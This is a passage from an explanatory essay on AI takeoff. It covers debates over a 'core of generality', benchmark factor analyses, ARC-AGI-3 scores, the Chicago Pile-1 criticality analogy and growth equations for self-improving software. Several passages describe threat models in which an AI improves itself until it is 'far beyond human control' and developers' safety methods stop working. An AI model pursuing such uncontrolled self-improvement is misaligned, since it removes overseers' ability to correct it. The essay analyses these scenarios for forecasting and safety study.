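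Ruthenis also thought that once a system can build new concepts on ones it has invented, it no longer has to wait for experience to correct it at each step and can advance as fast as it can think. He took protein folding as a sign of how much there is to find this way, since AI had found better ways to predict protein shapes from existing data. His critic replied that AI research already has loops of this kind, in which better AI helps researchers build better AI, and saw no reason for the new one to be much more powerful. AlphaFold 2 also fits the critic's view rather well, because it made its discovery without being general.

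### Whether a core would arrive suddenly

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds AI safety work, summarised Yudkowsky's position in a discussion he published with Yudkowsky and Bensinger. He imagined all possible minds spread over a landscape with a "pit of generality" in it. An AI that gets close enough to the edge will fall in, meaning that it will keep improving until it is far beyond human control.

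Yudkowsky divided this into a slide, an edge and a fall. The slide is a period when an AI gains a great deal from added compute or longer training. The edge is the point where it becomes able to improve itself to superintelligence, and the fall is what happens next. He was sure that an AI that slid far enough would go over the edge, but not sure how fast it would slide. The slide and the edge might or might not come at nearly the same time.

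Yudkowsky was also unsure where the edge was. He thought that John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the 20th century, could very likely improve himself to superintelligence if he could think much faster, read his own source code and experiment on copies of himself. Yudkowsky was certain that an AI well above von Neumann's level would be over the edge, but thought a less intelligent one might be too. Tallinn answered that humans seem to have ended up right on the edge, which limits how sharp it can be. If a slightly better brain were enough to go over it, stopping just short would be a remarkable coincidence.

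Even Ruthenis didn't expect the core to show its full power at once. When it first forms, it may control only a small part of the system, which keeps using its old patterns for most things. Humans similarly lived by hunting and gathering for many thousands of years after their brains reached modern size.

Ruthenis didn't find this reassuring. Developers who studied such a system would mostly learn about its old patterns, and their safety methods might fail once the core took over. He also worried that, because language models already have far better patterns than any animal, adding a core to one might take it through the weak stage within a few steps of a single training run. A critic asked why the improvement shouldn't stop below human level. Ruthenis answered that nobody would recognise a weak general system as one, so its developers would keep training it.

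This part of his argument depends on how much the core needs to learn before it is useful. If it can immediately use all the knowledge in the old patterns, it could arrive very suddenly. If it has to learn when to rely on them and when to override them, that learning will take time and compute, and developers should see some of the results along the way.

### Early and weak generality

Christiano thought the first general AI systems would be much weaker than people, because designers who badly want generality will accept a system that is poor in other ways to get it early. In his view, people who expect a core of general intelligence to appear suddenly wrongly picture early AI as a person with a gradually shrinking handicap, which becomes general only when it has caught up with people in everything else.

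Christiano also suspected that researchers could already build a general AI if they tried. It would keep learning and, given enough time, become as capable as anyone liked, but it would be so slow that nobody had a reason to build it. He said the argument was too complicated to set out in the essay, and Yudkowsky could not see what it had to do with the speed of takeoff. The claim does matter for treating a core as a marker of danger. If Christiano was right, the first system with a core could be quite harmless, and a core would not be what made a later system dangerous.

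Yudkowsky called the idea that generality would arrive early, in a weak system, "very plausibly true", but he denied that the system would stay weak for long. He predicted that its success would excite people and that somebody would give the project a hundred times as much compute. Christiano's view required several years after that in which AI doubled the economy without ending the world, and Yudkowsky saw nothing in the argument that guaranteed those years.

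He added that a crude core might be the system's only weakness. The first primates to think deeply couldn't write computer programs as well as Codex, do exact arithmetic or read their own memories. An AI with a crude core could have all these abilities from the start, and somebody could also train it to a superhuman level at Go in a day.

The more expensive the first general system is, the harder it would be for anyone to provide a hundred times the compute. If a small team finds the core in a $10 million training run, a large company could spend $1 billion on the next one almost immediately. If a large company finds it in a $1 billion run, the next would cost $100 billion, and there might not be enough processors in the world to do it quickly. The compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes more than three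 years.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected less than five years between AI of roughly human ability and AI that could destroy the world if somebody scaled it up, so even the slower case would fit his forecast. But the slower case would also give developers about three generations of general systems, each with roughly four times the compute of the last, to study and sell before compute had increased a hundredfold. Yudkowsky's scenario is much more plausible if the core comes from a small experiment that nobody has yet scaled up, or if the system can make good use of a hundred times more inference compute as soon as it exists.

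## Tests for a general core in AI systems

In 2021 Christiano asked whether the curves that relate a model's size to its loss would look distinctive as a system reached the core of generality. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether those curves had jumped when researchers adopted transformers, the network design behind GPT-3. Christiano thought they had hardly jumped, compared with the gain from making models larger. He added that transformers came before people began testing the tasks they help with most. This left open Yudkowsky's suggestion that the change might show first on a few unpopular tasks.

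Average loss can easily hide such a change. Suppose a task makes up one ten-thousandth of the text on which developers measure a model's loss. If the model suddenly masters the task and its loss on that text falls from 2 to 0.5, the overall loss falls only from 2 to 1.99985. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence against a core, and anyone looking for a core has to examine tasks separately.

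Neither man listed what he expected to see there, but their views imply different patterns. If a compact mechanism lets a system master fields outside its training, the system should improve at many unfamiliar tasks together when that mechanism appears, including some that no developer has worked on. It should also need fewer examples to learn a new task, and its weak areas should catch up at about the same time. On Christiano's view, progress on a task depends mainly on the effort people put into it, so weak areas would catch up one by one as developers worked on them, and several intermediate systems would appear along the way.

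Rapid progress on a single neglected task fits both views, because Christiano also expects quick gains where nobody has spent much effort. He would find it much harder to explain one system jumping ahead on several neglected tasks at once without special training.

### One factor behind many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single factor, general intelligence. Researchers now apply his method, factor analysis, to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

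They begin with correlations between benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that models' scores on two benchmarks rise together in exact proportion, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. The researchers then look for one weighted combination of the scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much the models differ. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the best combination accounts for this share of the variance:

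(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

The share is 20 percent for five unrelated benchmarks and 77 percent for five whose correlations with each other are 0.71.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. One factor explained 90 percent of the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 60 percent in typical studies of people. But newer models beat older ones at almost everything, which makes any two benchmarks look related. When Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71 and one factor explained 77 percent of the variance.

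Studies with more models also found a strong common factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that a general factor explained 66 percent of the variance across 591 models and 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75 percent across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in creative tasks, with one factor explaining 81.5 percent of the variance across 83 models and six domains.

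The number of factors is less certain. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors in a sample of 29 models, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one that explained almost 70 percent of the variance, but could detect up to three. Still, a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, almost as high as the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category.

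### Why a common factor doesn't prove a common mechanism

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even when no general ability exists. Suppose there are 1,000 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 700 of them. Any two tests will share about 490 skills, which is 70 percent of the skills each test uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.7. Across five such tests, one factor will explain 76 percent of the variance. Krakauer's result is almost exactly the same, and it is what one would expect if language models worked by combining a huge number of shallow patterns, as Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 did.

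Models also differ in ways that affect all their scores at once. A company with more money can train a larger model on more text about every subject. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, general ability correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. The comprehension factor in the 2023 study of 29 models correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

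The tests may also be too similar. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability, an important part of human intelligence tests, and thought this might have inflated their result. They preferred to call what they found "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was intelligence or only learned achievement.

A more basic problem is that factor analysis explains differences between models, not what they have in common. If every model had an equally good core, it would not cause any of the differences in their scores, and the analysis would miss it. If only one model in 600 had a core, that model would just look unusually strong. A general factor is therefore compatible with all the models having a core, or none.

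This also makes changes in the factor hard to interpret. Krakauer argued that if AI were approaching general intelligence, one factor should explain more and more of the variance. Instead, its share fell from 92 percent among models from the year to March 2024 to 77 percent among those from the following six months, which he attributed to companies specialising. But each group contained only seven models, and the share could also have fallen because all the companies' models had acquired the same general ability and now differed mainly in other respects.

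Krakauer also found that when he removed the general factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative. He concluded that gains in one ability came at the expense of another. But some negative correlations are unavoidable. Removing something close to the average of five scores leaves five remainders that add up to about zero, so when one is high, the others must be lower on average. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The correlations between specific benchmarks are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still had a correlation of 0.59, while the correlation between primary-school arithmetic and graduate-level science was −0.80.

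### Whether the frontier jumped

Even if a common factor cannot reveal a core, it provides a rough scale on which a jump might show up. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 39 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, along with a number a that describes how quickly scores on the benchmark rise as capability grows. The expected score is

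1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope parameter a of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 12 percent, one at 150 should score 50 percent, and one at 160 should score 88 percent. Steady progress can therefore look like a sudden jump on a single benchmark. Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem, because some are always in the part of the curve where scores change quickly.

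Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (released August 2025) scores 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and o1 about 142 in December 2024. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives Astra 167.

Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90 percent faster than before. At that rate, the best score would have reached about 166 in the 13 months after GPT-5, so Astra was less than a month ahead of the trend. Even a jump of one year's progress above the trend would have put Astra at about 181.

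The clearest change is therefore in the speed of progress since 2024. This is not what one would expect if a single system had suddenly acquired a core, but it might still be the start of something important. Epoch AI detects accelerations by looking for one date on which the rate changes, and it points out that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

The size of any jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. In 2021, when Christiano proposed comparing AI's progress from year to year, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested tracking how much compute a given task takes, which doesn't require a scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought this would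 be interesting to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

The index could also miss the kind of system Yudkowsky described. A model that was mediocre on most benchmarks but improving very fast on a few unpopular tasks would get a low score, as specialised models sometimes do now. Detecting such a model requires tasks that developers have not spent years working on.

### Games without instructions

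ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games for testing how well an AI system handles unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence, released it in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of coloured squares and offers a few actions, and the player has to work out what they do and how to win. For example, a player might discover that one key moves a block, that certain squares change the block's shape, and that a door opens only when the block matches a symbol. Later levels add more rules. People can solve all of the games without special preparation.

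A system scores zero on any level it doesn't finish. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions a capable human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best system was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 percent by the ARC Prize Foundation's revised figures. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026).

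Squaring makes this rise look larger than the underlying improvement. A score of 0.50 percent could mean that a system finished every level in about 14 times as many actions as a person, while 62.7 percent could mean that it needed about 1.3 times as many. On those assumptions, efficiency rose 11-fold while the score rose 125-fold. This is only an illustration, because the early systems probably failed many levels outright. Still, a system with a low score on the benchmark can have a fair amount of ability.

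Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes each screen to the model, carries out the model's chosen action and keeps a record of the game. The 62.7 percent came from the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. The higher score came from the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which used OpenAI's own features to decide what to keep in the limited text the model can work with at once.

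OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation considers the lower figure the proper one for comparing Astra with other models, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. The Next Web raised an objection in the title of a September 2026 article, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

That title is slightly overstated, because no harness could have won the games without a very capable model. If OpenAI's features help with any long task, it seems reasonable to count them as part of the system, just as one would let a person take notes. If they suit these games in particular, the 99.9 percent score is weaker evidence of what Astra could do elsewhere. Either way, the standard result was already more than 100 times the best score at release.

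The rise over those five months is the closest thing so far to what Yudkowsky described, since general benchmarks showed no comparable jump. But Opus 5 fell between the two extremes, six weeks before Astra and from a different company. ARC-AGI-3 also stopped being an unpopular task when it was released. The scored games were hidden, but developers knew the format and could practise on similar games. Christiano would expect fast progress after a new target appears.

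Other tests of novelty have the same weakness. Ruthenis, whose *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* predicts a sharp jump when AI becomes general, considered testing a model's ability to do science by training it only on material from before a certain date, then checking whether it makes later discoveries. If the interval between the training material and the discoveries is short, the older material may already contain most of what the model needs, and it could succeed by combining familiar ideas. If the interval runs from 1940 to 2020, most people would fail too. Ruthenis accepted that a suitable interval might exist between these but doubted that anyone would know how to choose it.

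### A profile of separate abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as generally intelligent if its abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapted a theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities. They tested ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
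|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in under two and a half years, but the gains were very uneven. Reasoning, mathematics and hearing made up 19 of the 30 points gained, and three abilities did not improve at all. OpenAI had trained its newer models to reason at length and to handle images and sound, so these gains fit Christiano's expectation that abilities improve where developers make an effort. If a core had appeared between the two models, one might have expected memory to improve too, although a system could conceivably have a core but nowhere to store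 what it learns.

The total can mislead because a high score in one area makes up for a zero in another. A person who forgot every working day by the next morning would lose only 10 points, but would find it hard to keep most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers partly hide models' lack of long-term memory by giving them very large context windows, which let a model look back over a long task without having learned anything permanently. That may also be why the choice of harness mattered so much for Astra.

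Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found another sign that companies shape their models' abilities. After Epoch removed the general factor from its benchmark data, the largest remaining pattern mostly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models from the others. Claude models tended to do relatively well on long tasks that involve using software and relatively badly on images and mathematics.

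Two tests by the same foundation gave striking evidence of uneven ability in 2026. In ARC-AGI-1, a system sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent, but a preview version of the same model scored only 0.37 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The scores are not on the same scale, since only ARC-AGI-3 squares the result, but a person who can solve ARC-AGI-1's puzzles can normally learn to play ARC-AGI-3's games. Gemini could infer a rule from examples somebody else had chosen, but was extremely poor at exploring to find the rule for itself.

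This gap narrowed quickly. By September, Astra had scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, according to OpenAI, and 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Evidence of uneven ability therefore goes out of date within months, and it is better evidence that a particular model lacked a particular skill than that the whole approach lacks a core.

### How much data a system needs

A common objection is that AI systems learn far too slowly to count as generally intelligent, even if they score well on all these tests. In late 2025, one sceptic cited AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of human players in the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned from many human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times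 as much.

The gap is wider for language. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, about a hundred-thousandth as many. The human genome holds too little information to make up the difference.

The sceptic argued that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little data, rather than a large collection of fixed skills. He also thought developers could not make up for slow learning by collecting more data. There are almost no public transcripts of psychotherapy sessions, for example, and a business negotiator may face a situation that has never occurred before. He asked why no language model trained on millions of books had produced a correct new idea in any science. Astra has since proved open Erdős problems, so this is no longer true, at least in mathematics, where a computer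 can check the result.

The rest of the objection is stronger, but it mixes two kinds of learning. Developers need an enormous amount of data to train a model. Once trained, the model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its working text, which is much closer to how an adult learns a new game. ARC-AGI-3 measures this second kind of learning by counting actions, and the gap between AI and people on this measure shrank greatly in 2026. However, a model usually loses what it learned this way when the text is gone, so it can't build up experience over years as a person does.

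Efficient learning is probably a better sign of a core than a high total score, because the core is supposed to explain how people master fields that their ancestors never encountered. If so, the large amount of training data that present systems need is evidence that they lack a core or have a poor one. It is much weaker evidence that they are safe, because a developer has to pay for the training only once, after which a million copies can use the result, and a system that needed too many examples to learn biology and programming can still use both.

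### Generality in European law

The EU AI Act avoids most of these difficulties by defining generality much more loosely. It applies special rules to general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act's introductory text adds that a model should count as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained to predict parts of a large dataset.

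The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 turned this into a more practical test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That threshold is a hundredth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission makes exceptions for models that exceed the threshold but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or forecasting the weather.

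GPT-3 used about three times the required compute and could write about almost anything, so a similar model released today would normally qualify. Yudkowsky questioned how deep that generality went, which neither compute nor the type of output can measure.

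## The multiplication factor and self-sustaining improvement

Unlike a core of generality, criticality has a precise definition, at least in nuclear physics, where the term comes from. When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus may split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while the rest escape or are absorbed by atoms that don't split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. Each generation of fissions is larger than the last when k is above 1, but when k is below 1 the generations shrink and the reaction dies out.

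After n generations, the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of k^n. Yudkowsky's two values from the 2021 debate, 0.999 and 1.001, give very different results if the reaction runs for long enough:

| | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 generations | 99% of the original number | 101% |
| After 1,000 generations | 37% | 2.7 times |
| After 10,000 generations | 0.005% | 22,000 times |

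### The reactor under the stands

Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in late 1942 under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. It was a stack of graphite blocks, many of them holding lumps of uranium or uranium oxide. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. Strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, kept k below 1 until the team pulled them out.

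Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, put k at about 1.0006 with all the cadmium removed. On 2 December, he announced that the next withdrawal of the last rod would make the readings climb without levelling off. The team then let the reaction grow for 28 minutes, and it doubled about every two minutes. By the end it was about 16,000 times as strong, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The pile was still producing only about half a watt.

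A reaction with k at 1.0006 needs about 1,155 generations to double. Most neutrons leave the nucleus at the moment it splits, and in a graphite pile they last roughly a thousandth of a second. If all neutrons did this, the reaction would double in just over a second, too fast for anybody to control by hand.

Some fragments of split nuclei release neutrons only after seconds or minutes. These delayed neutrons make up about 0.65 percent of the total, but the delay is long enough to raise the average length of a generation to around 0.08 seconds. The doubling time is then about a minute and a half, close to what the team observed.

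The pile also needed the delayed neutrons to keep going, because without them k would have been about 0.994. If the team had raised k above roughly 1.0065, the reaction could have grown on the immediate neutrons alone, a condition called prompt criticality. At a k of 1.02, the reaction would have doubled about 20 times a second.

Fermi wrote that the delays made it "rather easy" to hold the pile at a constant level. An operator only had to move a rod a centimetre or two occasionally, mainly to correct for changes in air pressure. With the rod one centimetre from the critical position, the reaction took about four hours to change appreciably.

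### How the team measured its approach

A pile below criticality still contains some neutrons, because uranium atoms occasionally split without being hit. Each of these neutrons starts a chain that eventually dies out. Counting the first neutron, the average number in the chain is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

The pile therefore multiplies its natural supply of neutrons by 2 when k is 0.5, by 10 when k is 0.9, and by 1,000 when k is 0.999. A detector shows the reaction getting stronger long before it can sustain itself. If the team plots 1 divided by the detector reading, the curve falls towards zero as k approaches 1, so they can estimate where it will reach zero.

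Fermi's team did almost exactly this. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the unfinished pile, and the next morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. A larger pile gives a higher reading even when its materials are no better, so they adjusted for size by dividing the square of the pile's effective radius, R, by the foil's activity, A.

| Layers built | Foil activity, A (counts per minute) | R² ÷ A |
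|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The ratio reached zero at about layer 56, and the team stopped at layer 57. They could have predicted the zero point fairly well much earlier. A straight line through the ratios at layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at about layer 53, which errs slightly on the safe side. A line through the ratios at layers 51 and 54 gives layer 56.

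The measurements mattered because the team's calculations had been wrong. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, reports that the pile became critical at only three-quarters of the height the most cautious estimates required. Tests on smaller structures had made the materials seem slightly worse than they were. If the team had trusted those estimates and taken no readings, it could have kept stacking uranium far past the critical point.

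Physicists did something similar with bomb material. *Critical Mass Measurements*, a report from the Los Alamos laboratory, describes how they estimated the critical mass of enriched uranium without assembling one, by measuring how strongly two small spheres multiplied neutrons.

### What a nearly critical pile says about warning

At layer 54, the pile had nearly all the technology of the finished one, and its readings showed that criticality was about two layers away. This is evidence against the idea that the precursors of a self-sustaining system give little warning.

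The pile example supports Yudkowsky better on economic impact. The pile at layer 54 did nothing useful, so anyone who judged progress by electricity sales would have had no warning. Because of wartime secrecy, almost nobody outside the project knew about the readings either. If AI develops in the same way, the people running the experiments could have excellent evidence while the public and most governments have none.

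The warning also depended on theory. Fermi knew about neutrons, understood why they would multiply and could work out what to plot. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Yudkowsky and Soares credit this understanding with preventing a disaster in an experiment that lacked many of the precautions people would now expect. They think nobody understands AI even a fraction as well.

They add that Fermi could have been wrong. The hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test was three times as powerful as its designers had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. A similar surprise in Chicago might have raised k faster than anyone could put the cadmium back.

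The formula for a subcritical pile, though, implies a more gradual change when applied to AI research than Yudkowsky's comparison suggests. Suppose human researchers keep making improvements to AI, and each improvement leads to k more through better AI tools. With k at 0.5, AI doubles the total number of improvements. With k at 0.9, it multiplies them by ten, and with k at 0.999, by a thousand. Unless k rose very quickly, AI research would speed up enormously before it became self-sustaining, much as Christiano expects.

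The number of rounds of AI improvement matters too. If each round takes a month, 1,000 rounds take 83 years, and the difference between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001 matters little in practice. If each round takes an hour, 1,000 rounds take six weeks.

The warning could still fail if k rose in large steps. Fermi's team added thin layers of graphite and could stop after any of them. An AI developer that trains each new model with several times the compute of the last might go from a k of 0.5 to 1.1 without building a model in between. The warning could also fail if the developer measured too early. Fermi noticed that when k was just below 1, the reaction took a long time to reach its final level. A developer who tested a nearly critical AI system for a week might likewise see only a small part of the improvement it would eventually produce.

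### From Turing to Yudkowsky

In 1950, before AI was a field, the mathematician Alan Turing compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering a nuclear pile. He thought that in most minds an idea leads to fewer than one further idea on average, but that a few minds are "supercritical" and might build a whole theory from it. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good made the argument about self-improvement in 1965. Toby Ord's analysis *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts how Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

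Good's conclusion needs another premise that his argument doesn't establish, which is that a gain in intelligence produces at least a proportional gain in the next machine. Suppose making an AI 10 percent better at design lets it build a successor that is 5 percent better still, which then builds one 2.5 percent better, and so on. The improvements continue forever, but no machine is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first.

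In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after reaching some threshold of criticality. He used Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, to explain how large the effect of a slightly bigger gain could be, and contrasted an AI whose improvements each trigger 0.9994 further improvements with one whose improvements each trigger 1.0006. He also warned against confusing the speed of AI research with the speed of a running AI, since the years physicists spent getting to the first reactor did not determine how fast the reaction inside it went.

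This distinction is useful, but the essay doesn't show that AI has anything like a fixed multiplication factor. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the problem in more economic terms, asking how much ability an AI gains by investing its existing ability in improving itself, and whether that return shrinks as the easy improvements run out. He considered evidence from human evolution, computer chips and chess programs, and proposed that each side write down the return curves it believed in, so that they could then say which curves the historical evidence ruled out.

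The 2013 report also metaphorically described the world economy as having a k of roughly 1, because its growth had been roughly exponential for decades. But in a pile with k = 1, the reaction doesn't grow unless something else adds neutrons. For the economy, k = 1 meant steady exponential growth, with collapse below it and an explosion above it. This meaning of k is much closer to how economists now model self-improving AI than to how a pile works.

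Nuclear weapons make the analogy easy to misunderstand. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, pointed out that the comparison concerns how suddenly one pile becomes active, not the sudden increase in the power of explosives in 1945. Ordinary explosives also work by chain reactions, so the new weapons' distinguishing feature was their source of energy. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, so even if explosives had improved smoothly from then until 1945, they would have made about a thousand years of progress every year. The jump in explosive power is therefore not evidence that a chain reaction in AI research would have such a large effect.

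### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson doubted that a small group could set off a chain reaction of improvements and keep it to itself. In November 2008, he asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that makes tools for improving its other tools. It plans to keep them secret and go on improving them until it can take over most of the world's industries. The scenario appears near the beginning of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of their exchanges.

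Hanson agreed that tools improve one another, as when people use computers to design better computers. But he thought these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's best real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team built many of those tools. In a famous 1968 demonstration, it showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, video conferencing, email and linked documents. Hanson thought that if a group with a few great insights could improve itself into overwhelming power, Engelbart's team should have been a good candidate. But its tools didn't make it radically better at building tools, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding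 and the team broke up.

Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these insights usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor could use its output to improve itself further. A better computer mouse slightly helps the person who designs the next one, but it doesn't give them a better brain. He thought UberTool would have to invent something on the scale of animal or human brains, and that an AI able to redesign its own thinking might qualify.

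Hanson's objection has a close equivalent in Chicago Pile-1. Smyth gives multiplication factors of 1.03 to 1.07 for the pile's materials, but those figures apply to an infinitely large structure. Many neutrons escape through the surface of a finite pile, so the factor for the completed pile was only 1.0006. A much smaller pile of the same uranium and graphite could not have sustained a reaction.

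In these terms, Hanson thought that any single team's improvements leak out to others, and that the team also depends on improvements made elsewhere. The world economy might be large enough to sustain the reaction even if no part of it could do so alone. He noted that information had become much easier to copy by the time of the Industrial Revolution, and thought this was one reason no single group of industrialists left everyone else far behind.

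This objection is strong against a small team with one clever program, but weaker against a company that can run a million copies of an AI researcher, because the copies could supply many of the small insights that Engelbart had to get from outside. Even so, Hanson's argument shows that a self-sustaining process doesn't have to be confined to a single system. AI research could become self-sustaining across a whole industry while competitors continued to copy each other, and then no single system would be the first to pass the marker.

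### A growth equation for software

Economic models replace k with the returns parameter, r, which describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025) explain the idea in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, it has found a way to run twice as efficiently, so the same processors can now run two copies.

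If the next doubling in efficiency takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the resulting four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows because research gets harder faster than the workforce grows. But if the next doubling takes only three papers instead of six, the two copies finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Progress keeps a steady pace when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

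To turn this into an equation, let S be the quality of AI software and R all the research anybody has ever done on it. The model assumes that

S ∝ R^r

so that S doubles r times whenever R doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total research makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, it makes the software only about 41 percent better.

Next, suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of processors. Research then proceeds at a speed proportional to S:

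dR/dt ∝ R^r

To double S, the AI has to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one, while the workforce doing it is twice as productive. Dividing one by the other shows how long each doubling takes compared with the last:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before. If r is 1, they all take the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is 1.2, each takes 11 percent less time. The differences build up as follows if the first doubling takes one month:

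| r | Months for 5 doublings (32-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.3 | 24.6 | 164 |
| 0.95 | 5.4 | 11.8 | 28.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.05 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| 1.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 8.3 |

With r at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months. Nobody expects this, because r must fall as software approaches the best that a given number of processors can run. The equation may still describe a long period before software gets close to that limit. Eth and Davidson roughly guessed that the present value of r was between 1 and 4.

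### Where software differs from a pile

The table shows a serious problem with using r = 1 as a marker. An AI with r = 0.95 makes its software a thousand times better in just under 12 months, and one with r = 1.05 does so in just under 9. Both would be extraordinary, and an observer could hardly tell them apart during the first few doublings. The two paths differ greatly only after many more doublings, and by then the software may have reached its limits.

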